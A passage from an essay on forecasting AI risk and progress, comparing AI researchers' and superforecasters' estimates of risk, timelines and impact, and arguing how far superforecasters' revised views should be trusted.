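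The converts' estimates of the risk also matter. Half of the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 put it at 10% or more, and the average was about 18%. Those answers lend some support to an early writer who said 10% or 20%, but count somewhat against one who said 99%, because most of the people who came to share the concern gave much lower estimates.

Superforecasters are the sceptical group that moved. Those who answered the longitudinal panel's question about AI's impact in both 2025 and 2026 moved about twice as far as the experts, so new members can't explain the change. Copying the experts was possible, since the Forecasting Research Institute had made the first answers public, but it would not explain why superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts on some questions. The median superforecaster expects AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028,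 while the median expert says 2030. New evidence is the likelier explanation, but both groups saw the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

A reader can reasonably trust superforecasters more on AI's impact than a year earlier, because they corrected an estimate they later judged too low. That trust doesn't necessarily extend to their view of the danger. They now expect AI to have a larger impact, but on this evidence they are no more worried about it than experts are. In the same survey, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. Their 0.38% estimate for extinction comes from the 2022 tournament, before most of the progress that changed their minds about AI's impact, so a reader who still uses it is relying on an old estimate.
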